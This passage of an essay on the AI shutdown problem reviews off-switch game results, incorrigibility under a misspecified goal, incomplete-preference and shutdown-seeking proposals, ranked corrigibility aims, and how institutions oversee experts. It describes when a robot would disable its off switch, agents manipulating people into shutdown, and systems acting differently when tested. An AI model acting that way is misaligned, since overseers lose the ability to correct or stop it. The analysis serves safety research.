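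A robot is sometimes right not to let a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler shouldn't have an off switch. But the robot makes the same calculation when its confidence is unjustified. If it is certain but mistaken, and the human wants to stop it, it will conclude that she is wrong.

The kind of error the human makes also affects whether the robot should defer to her. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) let the human err at different rates with good and bad actions. If she never stops a good action but sometimes allows a bad one, deferring is never worse than acting. Even if she approves everything, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting. If she never allows a bad action but stops good ones more than two thirds of the time, the robot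 does better by bypassing her. In this game, then, an overcautious overseer gives the robot more reason to disable the switch than a careless one does, even though an overseer who approves everything provides no protection.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more options, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. The game also has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If it had others, the robot might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide for itself.

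Unlike the chemist, the robot has no aims of its own. If it did, perhaps because it had learned a goal its designers never intended, the human's decision about whether to stop it would give it no information about what it cares about. An action worth 10 to the robot would be worth only 6 on average if it deferred to a human who was 40 percent likely to stop it.

### Replies and later proposals

Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. They imagined an agent designed to maximize people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect it to change course if they tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent is uncertain which drugs make people feel most satisfied and would willingly learn this from them. But it would resist if the programmers tried to stop it from drugging people, because it isn't uncertain about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

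Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) makes a similar point about programming errors. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a person wants. Carey constructs cases in which a mistake in the range of goals the system considers removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the list of possible goals leaves out the true one, the system can rule out all the others it should have taken seriously and become certain of something false. Carey therefore recommends systems whose shutdown doesn't depend on the programmers having got the whole model right. This seems like a serious objection, since people need an off switch most when something in the design is wrong.

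The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved further theorems about the shutdown problem. They show that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent the button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give something up to do so, and that more patient agents will give up more. He suggests dropping the usual assumption that an agent can compare any two outcomes. An agent that is exactly indifferent between stopping after three hours and running for five will choose the longer run if someone adds a dollar to it. An agent that can't compare the two won't, much as a person torn between two careers usually stays torn when one offers slightly better pay. Such an agent could still prefer doing more work to doing less in runs of the same length.

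Thornley needs further assumptions to show that an agent with this lack of preference won't give anything up to affect the button. His proposal also assumes that developers can train such preferences into an advanced system and that they will last. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly like this, which is a start but provides little evidence about a system that can plan for months.

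Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal. Such an agent has less use for power or a long life, and if it became dangerously capable, it might reveal this by finding a way to switch itself off. The obvious danger, covered by the third condition, is that it would threaten or manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can overcome this, but their proposal still assumes that developers can give an agent exactly the final goal they choose.

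*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a more recent proposal by Nayebi (2025 preprint, 2026 workshop version), gives the agent five ranked aims: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It weights them so that the task can never outweigh the aims above it. For example, suppose the task's value ranges from −10 to +10 and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Deferring instead of acting raises the deference term from −43 to +43, a gain of 86. Lying less, doing less damage and doing the task better could together add at most 85, so the agent defers.

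This answers the problem of the robot that is certain, because the reward for deferring depends neither on the agent's confidence nor on the human's error rate. Nayebi also proves that if the agent makes small errors in learning its aims or planning its actions, the chance of a violation stays within a bound that grows with those errors. The result covers agents that the agent creates only if they inherit the same five aims.

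The proofs apply to an agent that really has these aims, and Nayebi says they aren't a ready-made solution for current language models. They also don't show that deferring leads to good results. That requires the human to switch the agent off whenever the evidence suggests that its action would do more harm than shutdown. If the human approves everything, the agent's obedience provides no protection. The agent also counts any action without approval as a failure, so it has to ask before every step, which overloads its superior just as the enemy's divisions overloaded Ashby's general.

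Nayebi also proves that if an attacker has altered the agent, no program can determine in every case whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but a superior that relies on this has to keep checking.

### Experts and institutions

People routinely direct others who have more expertise than they do. A board hires an engineer to run a company whose products no board member could design. A thesis advisor supervises a student who soon knows more about the topic than she does, and a hospital's managers can suspend a surgeon whose work they couldn't do. These arrangements work well enough to show that superiors don't have to be more capable than their subordinates.

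Aghion and Tirole help explain how a superior can direct an expert who knows more than she does. She doesn't have to understand every proposal if the expert's aims are fairly close to hers, and she can choose and train her experts to bring their aims closer. She can also let an expert go ahead without approval and step in later if something goes wrong. Suppose stopping a project loses her 3 units of benefit. She will let it run if a better choice would have gained her 2 units, and stop it if a better choice would have gained her 6. This works if she can see the damage in time and can still stop the project.

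Institutions can also ask other experts. If three surgeons each misjudge one case in ten, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in only about 3 percent of cases. A patient who doesn't understand surgery can therefore get better advice by following the majority than by relying on any one of the three.

Chin and colleagues offer another reason for optimism. They argue that people could keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, without directly controlling the AI systems around them, and that losing control at one level doesn't have to mean losing it at a higher one. Busseniers gives the example of building a shelter to stay dry, which doesn't require controlling the rain. By the same argument, people can lose control of what they care about because AI disrupts it, even if the AI is far from superintelligent and gains no control itself.

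The comparison with experts becomes weaker as the subordinate becomes more capable. A surgeon is better than the hospital's managers at surgery, but the hospital as a whole is far more capable than she is in nearly every other respect, including law, accounting, persuasion and computer security. It therefore still fits Benson-Tilsen's description of a superior that is only *mostly* superior. That description would not fit if the subordinate were an AI system that was better than the whole institution at most of these things.

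Some of the institution's methods would also work less well with AI systems. Asking several copies of one model the same question adds little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Human experts mostly need a salary, a reputation and other people's goodwill, and they fear prison. These needs and fears keep their aims fairly close to their employers' even when nobody is watching, but an AI system may not share them. Institutions have also had centuries to adapt to dishonest human experts, who work at roughly the same speed as the people checking them.

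None of this shows that institutions will fail to control AI that is moderately more capable than people, especially where they can check its results and reverse its actions. Unlike a surgeon's employers, developers can also run a saved copy of a system through the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail to see how its behavior changes. But these tests predict how the system will behave in use only if it can't tell that it is being tested, or behaves the same way regardless. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected emissions tests and polluted less during them than on the road.
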